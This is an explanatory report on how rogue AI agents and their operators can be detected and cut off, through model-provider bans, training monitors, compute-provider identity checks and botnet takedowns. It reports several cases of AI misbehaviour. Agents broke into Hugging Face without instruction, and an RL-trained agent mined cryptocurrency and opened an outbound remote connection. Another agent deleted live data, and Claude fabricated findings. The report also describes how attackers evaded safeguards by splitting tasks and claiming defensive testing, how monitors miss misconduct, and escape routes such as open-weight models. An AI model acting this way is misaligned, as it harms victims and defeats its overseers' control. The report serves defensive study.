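In practice, many websites leave such decisions to Cloudflare. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7 per cent of websites used its services in May 2026. Operators must register their keys with Cloudflare before it counts their traffic as verified. An open standard lets websites check signatures themselves, but a small site is unlikely to take the trouble. Cloudflare's policy on whom to verify could therefore matter more to a new operator than anything in the standard.

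Rescorla has since co-written an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). It describes a system that would let websites distinguish wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how much they accept, without tying a request to a specific sender. The working group scheduled 40 minutes each for this proposal and the signature draft at its July meeting (IETF, 2026). The anonymous system would suit the price-checking bot and could protect a website from a flood of requests. But it would be little use to the victim of an intrusion, who needs to know whose agent broke in.

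## Cutting off access to the model

A rogue agent that is turned away by one website can try another, but the company that runs the agent's model can stop it everywhere, because the agent needs the model at every step. When the company closes an account, all of that account's sessions stop, however many machines the harness is running on.

Besides the agent's actions, a provider also sees its instructions, which a victim almost never sees. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and looked independent, but Anthropic traced them all to one account and removed it before the sites had found much of an audience. A model provider can sometimes see people planning such a campaign, whereas a social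 media company usually notices it only once its posts are circulating.

The provider can't follow the operation once the output leaves its service. Anthropic relies on public reporting and data from other companies to find out what happens next. It also can't see what a customer does with another company's model, and at least one hacker in the report used several models.

### From a flag to a ban

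*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic finds abusive accounts through its own investigators and automated safeguards, including classifiers that flag suspicious requests. Some leads come from outside. For example, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

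Investigators then examine what the account has been doing and try to find out who is behind it. Anthropic bans the accounts involved and, where it thinks appropriate, informs victims, authorities and other companies. It also adds the operator's habits to its automated checks, so it is more likely to recognise the same operator under a new name.

Investigations are often too slow to save the victim. In one case in the September 2026 report, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Only an automatic block could have stopped them in that time. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that immediately block some requests, such as requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk.

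Automatic blocks can also stop defenders from using a model. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the intrusion. Anthropic now has a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using its models for work that both attackers and defenders do. The programme would help a victim most if its staff had joined before the attack.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

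The best-known ban followed a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

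The group's harness divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People approved the main steps, such as breaking in, using stolen passwords and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

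The deception worked for a while, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and authorities. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded before it banned the accounts responsible.

Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began. MITRE, an American nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, dates it to September 2025. If that is right, the attackers had at most about two weeks before Anthropic noticed them.

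### Doubts about the 2025 report

Several security experts were unimpressed. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other organisations check whether the same attackers had broken into their systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator worried by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", by which LeCun meant AI companies that wanted rules that would favour them.

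Others doubted the central claim. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises their view that agents could not yet complete long attacks without human help and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

Anthropic concedes some of this in its report. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its summary, which had said the attackers made "thousands of requests per second". They had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

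Later events have largely removed the doubt about what agents can do. Sysdig, a cloud security company, documented an attack in May 2026 in which an agent started with a single known software flaw and reached a target's internal data. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Neither case proves that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in 2025. MITRE's catalogue entry doesn't prove it either, because its summary closely follows Anthropic's account.

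Beaumont's complaint was more serious for defenders. A ban works the same way whether the model did nine-tenths of the hacking or half, but without traces of the attack, outsiders could not look for further victims or tell whether the group had carried on with another model. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include such traces, known as indicators of compromise, for several of its cases.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

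Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them (560) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into.

Much of the misuse therefore takes place before an attack, when a provider can still prevent it. But a request to write malware can look much like ordinary programming, especially if the operator asks for one piece at a time. Guru and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the hackers used Claude Code, which Anthropic's honest customers also use for programming.

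Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the operator's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The 832 accounts include only banned ones on which Anthropic had enough detail and exclude hackers who escaped notice, so the figures can't show what share of hackers Anthropic catches.

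The analysis suggests that providers should look for accounts where the model carries an attack from one stage to the next with little human help. GTG-1002 stood out because its harness let Claude do this. The number of hacking techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. The least skilled operators used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, and GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score with 30, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing ways to detect attacks that Claude carries from stage to stage in this way.

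### The operations of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists five of the hacking cases.

| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Scale | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-aligned spies | More than 20 organisations targeted | No start or end date |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | No start or end date |
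| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 organisations taken through one software supplier | About three weeks on one stolen key |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in one campaign | About four days for that campaign |
| GTG-50029 | French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | A month on stolen keys |

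GTG-20006 targeted Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and makers of military drones. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports linking GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The operators used AI to write their malware, register web addresses, send deceptive emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Their agents also checked whether security products had begun to recognise the malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. People chose the targets and otherwise intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

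A ban can seriously disrupt an operation like this, because the operators then have to rewrite their malware by hand. But it doesn't remove malware already on a victim's computer or cancel stolen passwords. GTG-20006 also had scheduled jobs that renewed its access to victims' accounts and copied their files without human involvement, and any that were ordinary scripts could have kept working after the ban. Victims have to remove the malware, change their passwords and revoke the attackers' access themselves, so the provider needs to notify them quickly.

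It is hard to judge how quickly Anthropic acted, because its account of GTG-20006 doesn't give the dates when the operation began or lost access to Claude. The cases in Anthropic's report span December 2025 to August 2026, and the group was active for at least the several days it spent studying one stolen drone system. Anthropic should publish the time between the first misuse and the ban, which would be the most useful measure of how well a provider's monitoring works.

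### Stopping agents on a developer's own computers

When a developer's own agents go rogue, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the developer can stop them directly because no customer is running them. The hard part is noticing in time and deciding to stop them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already had systems to monitor its models' written reasoning but was not running them on the tests that went wrong. The company now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For its Astra models, it requires monitoring for all tool use.

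According to tbreak, the monitoring starts with classifiers that check a sample of the model's output. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the system is meant to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm before pausing the activity starts only once staff have been alerted.

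The main improvement is that a run now pauses unless staff can show that a severe alert is false. In late June, staff had let a run continue despite a correct diagnosis. OpenAI has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The restart rule could have mattered in July, when the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

The two limits still allow an hour to pass after detection, which is much less than the five and a half hours OpenAI took on 19 July. But on the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour. OpenAI's eventual goal is a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for a person. Such a system would sometimes stop harmless, expensive work by mistake, but a developer can undo that mistake by restarting the run, which makes it less serious than a data theft that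 can't be undone.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same kinds of behaviour, so the next incident will be a harder test. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that such monitors miss some misconduct.

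Companies that use agents without running the model can also stop them. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and block the credentials the agent needs. It would help a business whose agent is slowly working through the wrong customer records. It would have helped PocketOS less, unless someone had stopped the agent beforehand, because that agent deleted the firm's live data with one command.

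### New accounts and other models

A banned customer can come back under another name. Anthropic found influence operators using rotated accounts, foreign phone numbers and intermediaries that hid their location. In the largest example, reported in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic alleges that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. ThePrint puts the total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

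At its peak, this operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of at most about 860 per account. A busy programmer's coding agent could make as many, so an account with that much traffic might not look unusual. A provider has to find what connects the accounts, because closing them one at a time would leave thousands running.

A rogue agent's operator can also switch to an open-weight model, so that no provider can ban them. The agent might become less capable, since the strongest models are not open-weight, but perhaps not by enough to matter. Hugging Face found the open-weight GLM-5.2 good enough to investigate a serious intrusion, and OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the agents behind that intrusion. The operator still needs a computer to run the model, unless the agent copies its own weights to other people's machines.

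Bans are still worthwhile because they force an operator to spend time setting up again, which careless criminals may fail to do. They also give investigators a record of what the operator was trying to do.

### Stolen access

Some operators use someone else's account. Anyone who copies a customer's API key can use the model at that customer's expense. To the provider, the requests appear to come from a known customer, perhaps one who has followed the rules for years.

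Stolen keys kept two of the operations in the table going for weeks. The political hacker behind GTG-50029 operated for a month by mixing their own requests with those of the keys' rightful owners. GTG-50020 switched to a victim's keys automatically as soon as it had them. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems and the hackers did not break into its own.

There is also a market for stolen access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, and traces a campaign that resold the access it obtained. Anthropic describes resellers that replace each stolen key as it runs out. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic passwords.

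A provider can cancel a stolen key within moments of a report. But this also cuts off the rightful owner, whose products may depend on the key, so the provider has good reason to check first. Owners are often better placed than the provider to notice a theft, for example from an unexpected bill. Anthropic advises owners to protect their keys as carefully as the passwords to their most important systems, and to buy access only from authorised sellers.

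### Exposed model servers

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server may leave the server open to the internet, where strangers can use the model without an account. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, in more than 130 countries. Many probably run models too small to direct a serious attack, but Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* reports that three operators tried to run hacking tools or agents on its decoy servers between March and May 2026.

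In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported an agent built to look for such servers itself. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Symantec caught it over the summer with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out. The instructions were to find more targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software on the victims' machines. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

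The decoy recorded the instructions without following them, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not how well the agent worked. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from visitors looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files, so that number is not a count of agents.

An agent that borrows a model in this way has no account of its own for a provider to close. Some exposed servers pass requests on to a commercial model through their owner's paid account. The provider can still suspend that account, but the owner would lose access too. If the server runs an open-weight model, its owner has to secure the server or switch it off. The agent could then move to another exposed server if it looks for new ones.

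Operators who borrow a model have to send the agent's instructions to a machine they know nothing about. If that machine is a decoy, a defender can read what normally only a model provider would see. Symantec obtained the agent's whole plan this way, including the list of about 74 tools it could use. More decoys would make every free server a risk for the operators, and would cost much less than persuading 175,000 owners to secure their machines.

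## Finding and closing the rented computers

Operators who use an open-weight model have no model provider to ban them, but they still need computers, and many will rent them. The company that owns a rented computer can switch it off within seconds if it knows which one an agent is using. But while a model provider can read an agent's instructions, a compute provider mostly sees that a machine is busy, that someone is paying for it and that it is exchanging data with other machines.

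### What a compute provider can see

Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider learns a good deal just from billing. The provider charges by the hour for each chip, so it can calculate roughly how much computing a customer has used. It also knows which kind of chips the customer ordered and how they are networked, because the customer had to specify both.

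The cloud provider may know much less about who the customer is. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for US cloud companies, summarises responses from the industry and others to an earlier consultation. Respondents said that providers collected no standard set of details before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

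| What the provider can see | What it may reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, payment method | Whom to contact; whether several accounts share a card | Whether the name is real and the account is in its owner's hands |
| Type and number of machines | Whether they could run a large model | Whether they are running one |
| Hours of use and power draw | Whether the load is steady, occasional or suddenly higher | What the machines are calculating |
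| Network traffic | Which addresses the machine contacts, when and how much | The content, which is normally encrypted |

The harness and the model look different from this position. The server running the harness may resemble one that hosts a small website. If the agent uses a commercial model, the server regularly contacts the provider's addresses, but so do the servers of many honest businesses. A sizeable open-weight model needs a machine with specialised chips. That narrows the search, though people also rent such machines to train models, render films and run scientific simulations.

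Egan and Heim suggest that the type of cluster, its networking and the hours of use could help a provider distinguish training from inference. Even a perfect way to tell them apart would be of limited use for finding rogue agents, because inference for a shop's customer service assistant can look the same as inference for an agent that is breaking into the shop.

A provider could ask customers what they are doing, but Egan and Heim concede that the answers are hard to verify. Looking inside the machine would settle more cases, and providers often have the technical means to do this with ordinary rented servers. But customers pay partly for the provider's promise not to look, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make looking impossible.

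### From a complaint to a suspended server

Suppose a hospital discovers that someone has been guessing its passwords from a rented server. It looks up the server's IP address in a public register, finds the cloud company that holds the address and sends the company a complaint with extracts from the hospital's logs. The exact times of the guesses matter because cloud companies reassign addresses between customers. The company looks up who had the address at those times and checks its own traffic records for matching connections.

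If the records match, the provider knows which account the attack came from but not whether the account holder is to blame. The customer might be a criminal, a business whose server someone has taken over, or a security firm that the hospital itself hired to test its defences. While it investigates, the provider can stop the attack by blocking the server's outgoing traffic and leave the machine otherwise intact. Deleting the server would also stop the attack, but it would destroy the data of a customer who may be innocent, along with the harness's transcript, which may be the only record of who gave the agent its instructions and what they were.

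A complaint can also lead to the wrong person. In the Hugging Face intrusion, it would have led to the Modal customer whose machine the agents were using. Modal could have shut down that machine, but the model was running elsewhere, so the agents could have looked for another one.

Criminals can replace a closed server too. In support of its proposed rule, the Department of Commerce says that foreign hackers quickly move to new rented machines after an attack, often with another US provider, and are hard to track because they keep each registration only briefly. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Chinese and Russian hackers rent in the United States to get an American IP address, and that the law bars the National Security Agency from monitoring American networks.

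### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Victims can complain only if they notice something wrong, but in one well-documented case the first warning came from the cloud company's own security service. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes training an agent model called ROME. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The agent could run code, and it was supposed to stay inside a sandbox.

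Early one morning, a firewall run by Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital coins. The team met urgently and treated the alarm as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly set firewall rule or a break-in from outside.

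The violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alarms with its own records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the team saw in the model's logs for those episodes that the agent had started the actions that produced the traffic.

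The agent had diverted some of the team's rented chips from training to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This type of connection can let someone control the machine remotely, and defences against incoming traffic might not have stopped it because it started from inside. Nobody had asked the agent to do either of these things, and it did not need to do them to complete its tasks.

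The team explains these behaviours as side effects of reinforcement learning. The logs are good evidence that the agent acted without instructions, but weaker evidence about why. It would be a stretch to conclude that ROME was trying to earn money to keep itself running. For someone who has to stop an agent, it is more useful to know that the first warning came from conventional security software not designed to monitor AI, rather than from the team's own measures of how training was going.

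The firewall's records alone could not have identified the culprit, because a human intruder could have produced the same traffic. The agent's logs did identify it, but nobody had a reason to search them until the alarms gave the team specific times to check. A cloud company with a criminal customer would have only records like the firewall's. Those might be enough to suspend a server for mining, but not to establish that an AI agent was responsible.

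Mining is also easier to detect than most misuse, because it uses a lot of computing power and produces recognisable traffic. An agent that used the same machines to write fraudulent emails would be harder for a firewall to detect.

The team then collected examples of unsafe behaviour, built training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job in which changing protected system files looks like a shortcut, and trained the model on safe solutions. That may make the next version less likely to misbehave, but a cloud company can't assume that its customers have done the same.

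### Proposals to check who is renting

In a know-your-customer check, a provider verifies who a customer is before or while serving them. Banks have used these checks for decades to combat money laundering. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require them of compute providers whose customers use enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

Under their scheme, a provider would collect a company's registration details and the names of its directors and owners, and check them against government registers. The customer would describe in general terms what the computing was for, and the provider would watch for usage that didn't match, such as what looked like training by a customer who had described something else. The provider would also keep records and report customers who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government. One warning sign they suggest is an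 unclear source of funding, which could apply to a criminal's agent or to an agent that pays for its own computing.

They think such controls suit cloud computing better than chip sales, because a provider can cut off access at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip.

The scheme has not become law in the United States. The Department of Commerce's proposal of January 2024 came closer. It had two main parts:

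- US cloud companies would have to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.
- They would have to report to the department when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large AI model that could assist in cyberattacks.

The department could also have restricted accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers from a country that was a major source of abuse. The consultation closed in April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules worldwide, still listed the department as processing the responses.

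A milder proposal in Congress, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce, but would not require them to. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

One rule has taken effect. Since 19 November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted the remote use of advanced AI chips. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop foreign companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know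 that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

| Measure | Whose use it covers | Amount of computing that triggers it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Any customer above the threshold | About as much as training GPT-4 or Claude 2 took | Proposal |
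| Commerce rule, identity checks | Foreign customers | None | Proposed in 2024; not known to be final |
| Commerce rule, training reports | Foreign customers | Training a large model with potential for cyberattacks | Proposed in 2024; not known to be final |
| Cloud Security Act | Suspected foreign adversaries | Voluntary reports | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Remote access rule | Companies based in China, Macau and embargoed countries | "Significant" computing, measured by the chips' combined performance | In force since 19 November 2026 |

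### Why training thresholds say little about agents

Most of these measures respond to the fear that a hostile state or company will train a powerful model. Training takes an enormous number of calculations in one project, so a provider can hardly overlook a customer doing it. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and they expected their threshold to capture only a handful of models at first.

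An agent's operator needs computing only for inference, because someone else has already trained the model. The total depends on how many copies are running and for how long, and an observer can't tell from it what the copies are doing. A popular chatbot might use far more inference than a criminal's agent.

Egan and Heim left inference outside their scheme and acknowledged that some less advanced models were already useful for cyberattacks. They rejected a threshold low enough to capture every AI model because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. The November 2026 rule measures the capacity a data centre provides rather than a training run, so it can also apply to inference. But its focus is where large customers are based, so it isn't meant to cover a rogue agent that an American runs on a small rented server.

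The identity checks in the 2024 proposal would cover agents much better, since they would apply to a foreign customer who rented a single small server. They would also lose the main advantage of Egan and Heim's scheme, which was supposed to be cheap because it affected only a handful of AI developers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Cloud companies would not necessarily spend that much, but their costs would rise with the number of customers they had to check.

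### How identity checks fail

Egan and Heim briefly considered a customer that is an AI agent, behaving like a computer worm and looking for more machines to run on. They wanted providers to make sure that whoever rents computing power is a legitimate legal entity. An AI agent has no passport or company of its own, so a strict check would make it hard for the agent to open an account. But it may already have an account to use. The agents in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba cases all ran on computers that their developers had paid for, and each developer would have passed an identity check.

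When a person runs an agent, that person can try to pass the check by lying. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) warned the Department of Commerce that treating foreign customers differently would encourage criminals to pose as Americans or have an American sign up for them. It expected the rule to be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers and thought it might give defenders a false sense of security. According to The Record, cloud companies also argued that skilled hackers would fool them with false documents. The companies had a financial interest in saying so, since they would have had to pay for the checks, but IST made much the same point.

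An intruder can also avoid the check by using an account whose owner has already passed it. The think tank ITIF raised this objection in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It doubted that the rule would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts to stay hidden in American networks for a long time. It also feared that the paperwork would take staff and money away from looking for attacks. As with stolen model keys, the account's owner may be the first to notice the intruder.

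Resellers stand between the provider and the person using the machine. The Department of Commerce notes that some foreign resellers may not track who their customers are. A court order to the US provider would then produce only the reseller's name. The 2024 proposal would make providers responsible for their resellers' checks, which is sensible, but providers would still depend on resellers to carry out those checks honestly.

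A provider in another country may not be required to check anyone. Some respondents to the department's first consultation expected foreign customers to leave US providers if the US government imposed restrictions on them. If a provider ignores complaints and its government won't intervene, defenders elsewhere can block its addresses but can't switch off its machines. Egan and Heim therefore consider international agreement essential to their scheme in the long run.

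Nobody checks the identity of a person who runs an agent on their own hardware. Unless the chips need a licence to run, the only companies involved are the electricity and internet providers.

Despite these failures, the checks are still useful, though much more for speeding up attribution than for detecting an agent. Creating a false identity takes time and may leave evidence, and a real identity gives the police a name once somebody has complained.

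Banking history suggests that enforcement matters as much as the rules. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did little to enforce bank reporting requirements for more than a decade, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, for example by splitting large payments to stay below the reporting limit.

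IST preferred another option in the 2024 proposal, which would let the department exempt a provider from the identity checks if it had a good programme for deterring abuse. IST saw particular promise in providers joining a consortium to do this, perhaps with companies from friendly countries. A consortium looks more useful against rogue agents than collecting identity documents. An operator who loses a server at one company can open an account at the next, and the second company will know what the first one knows only if they share information. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to share information, but warned that US competition law might hinder this, so the government would have to clarify what is allowed.

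### Hidden agents inside AI companies

Some rogue agents might not need to rent computers, because they could use those of the company that developed them. METR examined this possibility in its early 2026 assessment of four AI companies. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they monitored the agents their staff used.

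METR concluded that any rogue deployment these agents started would not be highly robust. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

A company investigating itself has advantages over a cloud provider because it owns the computers, can read the agents' transcripts, and can stop a run without anyone's permission. METR's finding therefore can't be extended to an agent on machines rented from several firms in several countries, where no single investigator has all the records or the authority to shut down every machine.

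Events at OpenAI a few months later were broadly consistent with METR's reassuring finding, although the agents there were part of tests the company had started itself. OpenAI shut down nearly all the models involved within days of treating them as an emergency. But it took several alarms before the company did so, and METR's finding applies only after a company has decided to look.

The assessment has other limits, most of which METR discloses. Companies could withdraw without public notice, and could have their confidential information removed from the report. METR also wanted to keep good relations with them, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its main conclusions, which it stands by. The assessment's age is a more serious limit, since it covers the agents of February and March 2026 and METR expected the situation to change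 within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

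## How botnets are taken down

Operators who don't want to rent computers can hijack other people's. A network of hijacked devices is called a botnet. Criminals use botnets to steal passwords, send spam and disguise where their traffic comes from. Police, companies and volunteers were disabling botnets long before AI agents existed, and a victim would probably turn to the same people if an agent spread across thousands of hijacked machines.

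A takedown is a coordinated legal and technical operation to disable a botnet. For example, on 12 November 2026, police from several countries acted against three families of criminal software and seized 235 servers and 257 domain names, according to Shadowserver (2026), a nonprofit that tracks infected devices. Results vary widely. A takedown in 2008 failed after about two weeks, while the defenders who cut off the Conficker botnet in 2009 were still receiving its traffic in 2014.

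### The steps of a takedown

Defenders first work out how the hijacked devices receive their orders by taking the malware apart and watching what it tries to contact. In the simplest botnets, every device contacts a command server, and whoever controls that server controls the devices. The malware often finds the server by a domain name, such as example.com, so the operators can move to a new server without changing the malware. Some botnets also have a backup channel, which the operators can use to take the devices back if defenders miss it.

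The defenders then need legal authority. Before the 2014 operation against the GameOver Zeus botnet, the US government obtained two orders from a federal court, according to *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*. A criminal order let investigators identify the infected computers, and a civil order let them set up a new server and redirect the computers to it. Companies can also go to court, as Google has done against several botnets of TV boxes.

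Once they have the orders, police seize the command servers or have the domain names redirected. Each domain ending, such as .com or .ru, has a registry, an organisation that keeps the list of names and can block a name or point it to another server. Some registries do this when researchers ask, while others require a court order. Piscitello (2010) warns in *Conficker Summary and Review* that even a day's delay for a court order can hinder the response when malware uses a new list of names every day. Piscitello worked for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names.

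The server that receives the redirected traffic is called a sinkhole. Infected devices keep contacting it for commands but receive none. The sinkhole records each device's IP address and the time of contact, which an internet provider can use to find the customer. Counting devices this way is harder because many providers change their customers' addresses. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports 223 million addresses in Conficker's sinkhole records for 2009, although a high estimate of the botnet's peak size was 15 million computers.

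A sinkhole works only as long as someone maintains it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives the example of Srizbi, a spam botnet whose servers authorities took down in late 2008. The security company FireEye registered the domain names that the infected computers would try next. After about two weeks, FireEye could no longer afford to register more, and the operators regained control.

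Even a well-maintained sinkhole leaves the malware on the devices. Defenders can warn the owners through their internet providers, or a court can allow police to remove the malware remotely. Investigators also try to arrest the operators, who can otherwise build another botnet. An arrest can take years and may be impossible if the operators live in a country that won't extradite them.

### Conficker and 50,000 domain names a day

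Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. The Rendon Group cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, and reports that nearly everyone puts the number of infected computers above five million.

Every day, the infected computers generated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could work out the same list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. Researchers soon learned to predict the list too, but they had to block all 250 names every day because the author needed only one.

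At first, a company called Support Intelligence did much of this work, registering about 500 names a day at its own expense. It asked ICANN for help on 28 January 2009. Six days later, ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several registries met in Atlanta with security researchers. They agreed that the researchers would generate each day's list of names and the registries would block them. This voluntary effort became known as the Conficker Working Group.

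The botnet's author responded within weeks. A version discovered in February was due to start generating 50,000 domain names a day on 1 April, across about 110 domain endings, most belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to coordinate the blocking with more than 100 countries, and some registries would not act without a court order.

Each infected computer tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so about one in a hundred would have tried any given name that the group missed. The longer list made the defenders' work much harder, but it also made each missed name less harmful. The new version also let infected computers update each other directly, without using domain names. Some members of the group thought that this was the real threat and the long list was a distraction.

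According to Asghari and colleagues, the group made small errors twice in March, and the worm's author used them to update nearly a million of the botnet's computers. In April, the updated computers installed a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. In 2011, the FBI and foreign police arrested several people associated with the scheme, but it is not clear that any of them wrote the worm.

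Otherwise, the group largely succeeded in keeping the author away from the botnet. It was much less successful at removing the worm from people's computers, which it considers its biggest failure. Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm appeared, although the attackers had abandoned them long before.

Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had programmes that warned owners of infected computers through their internet providers and helped them remove malware. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that these programmes had no visible effect on how quickly the Conficker worm disappeared. Owners seemed to remove the worm even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP.

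The programmes may have done better against other malware. Some internet providers probably thought a disabled botnet was not worth contacting customers about, and much of Germany's response to Conficker came before its centre opened. But the owners of infected computers were still at risk, because the weaknesses that had let Conficker in could let in other malware, and some of the computers also had GameOver Zeus.

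Worms from Conficker's generation are still around. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that companies monitoring old industrial networks for the first time in years often find 10 to 70 of them. The infected computers are too old to run modern security software and too important to switch off.

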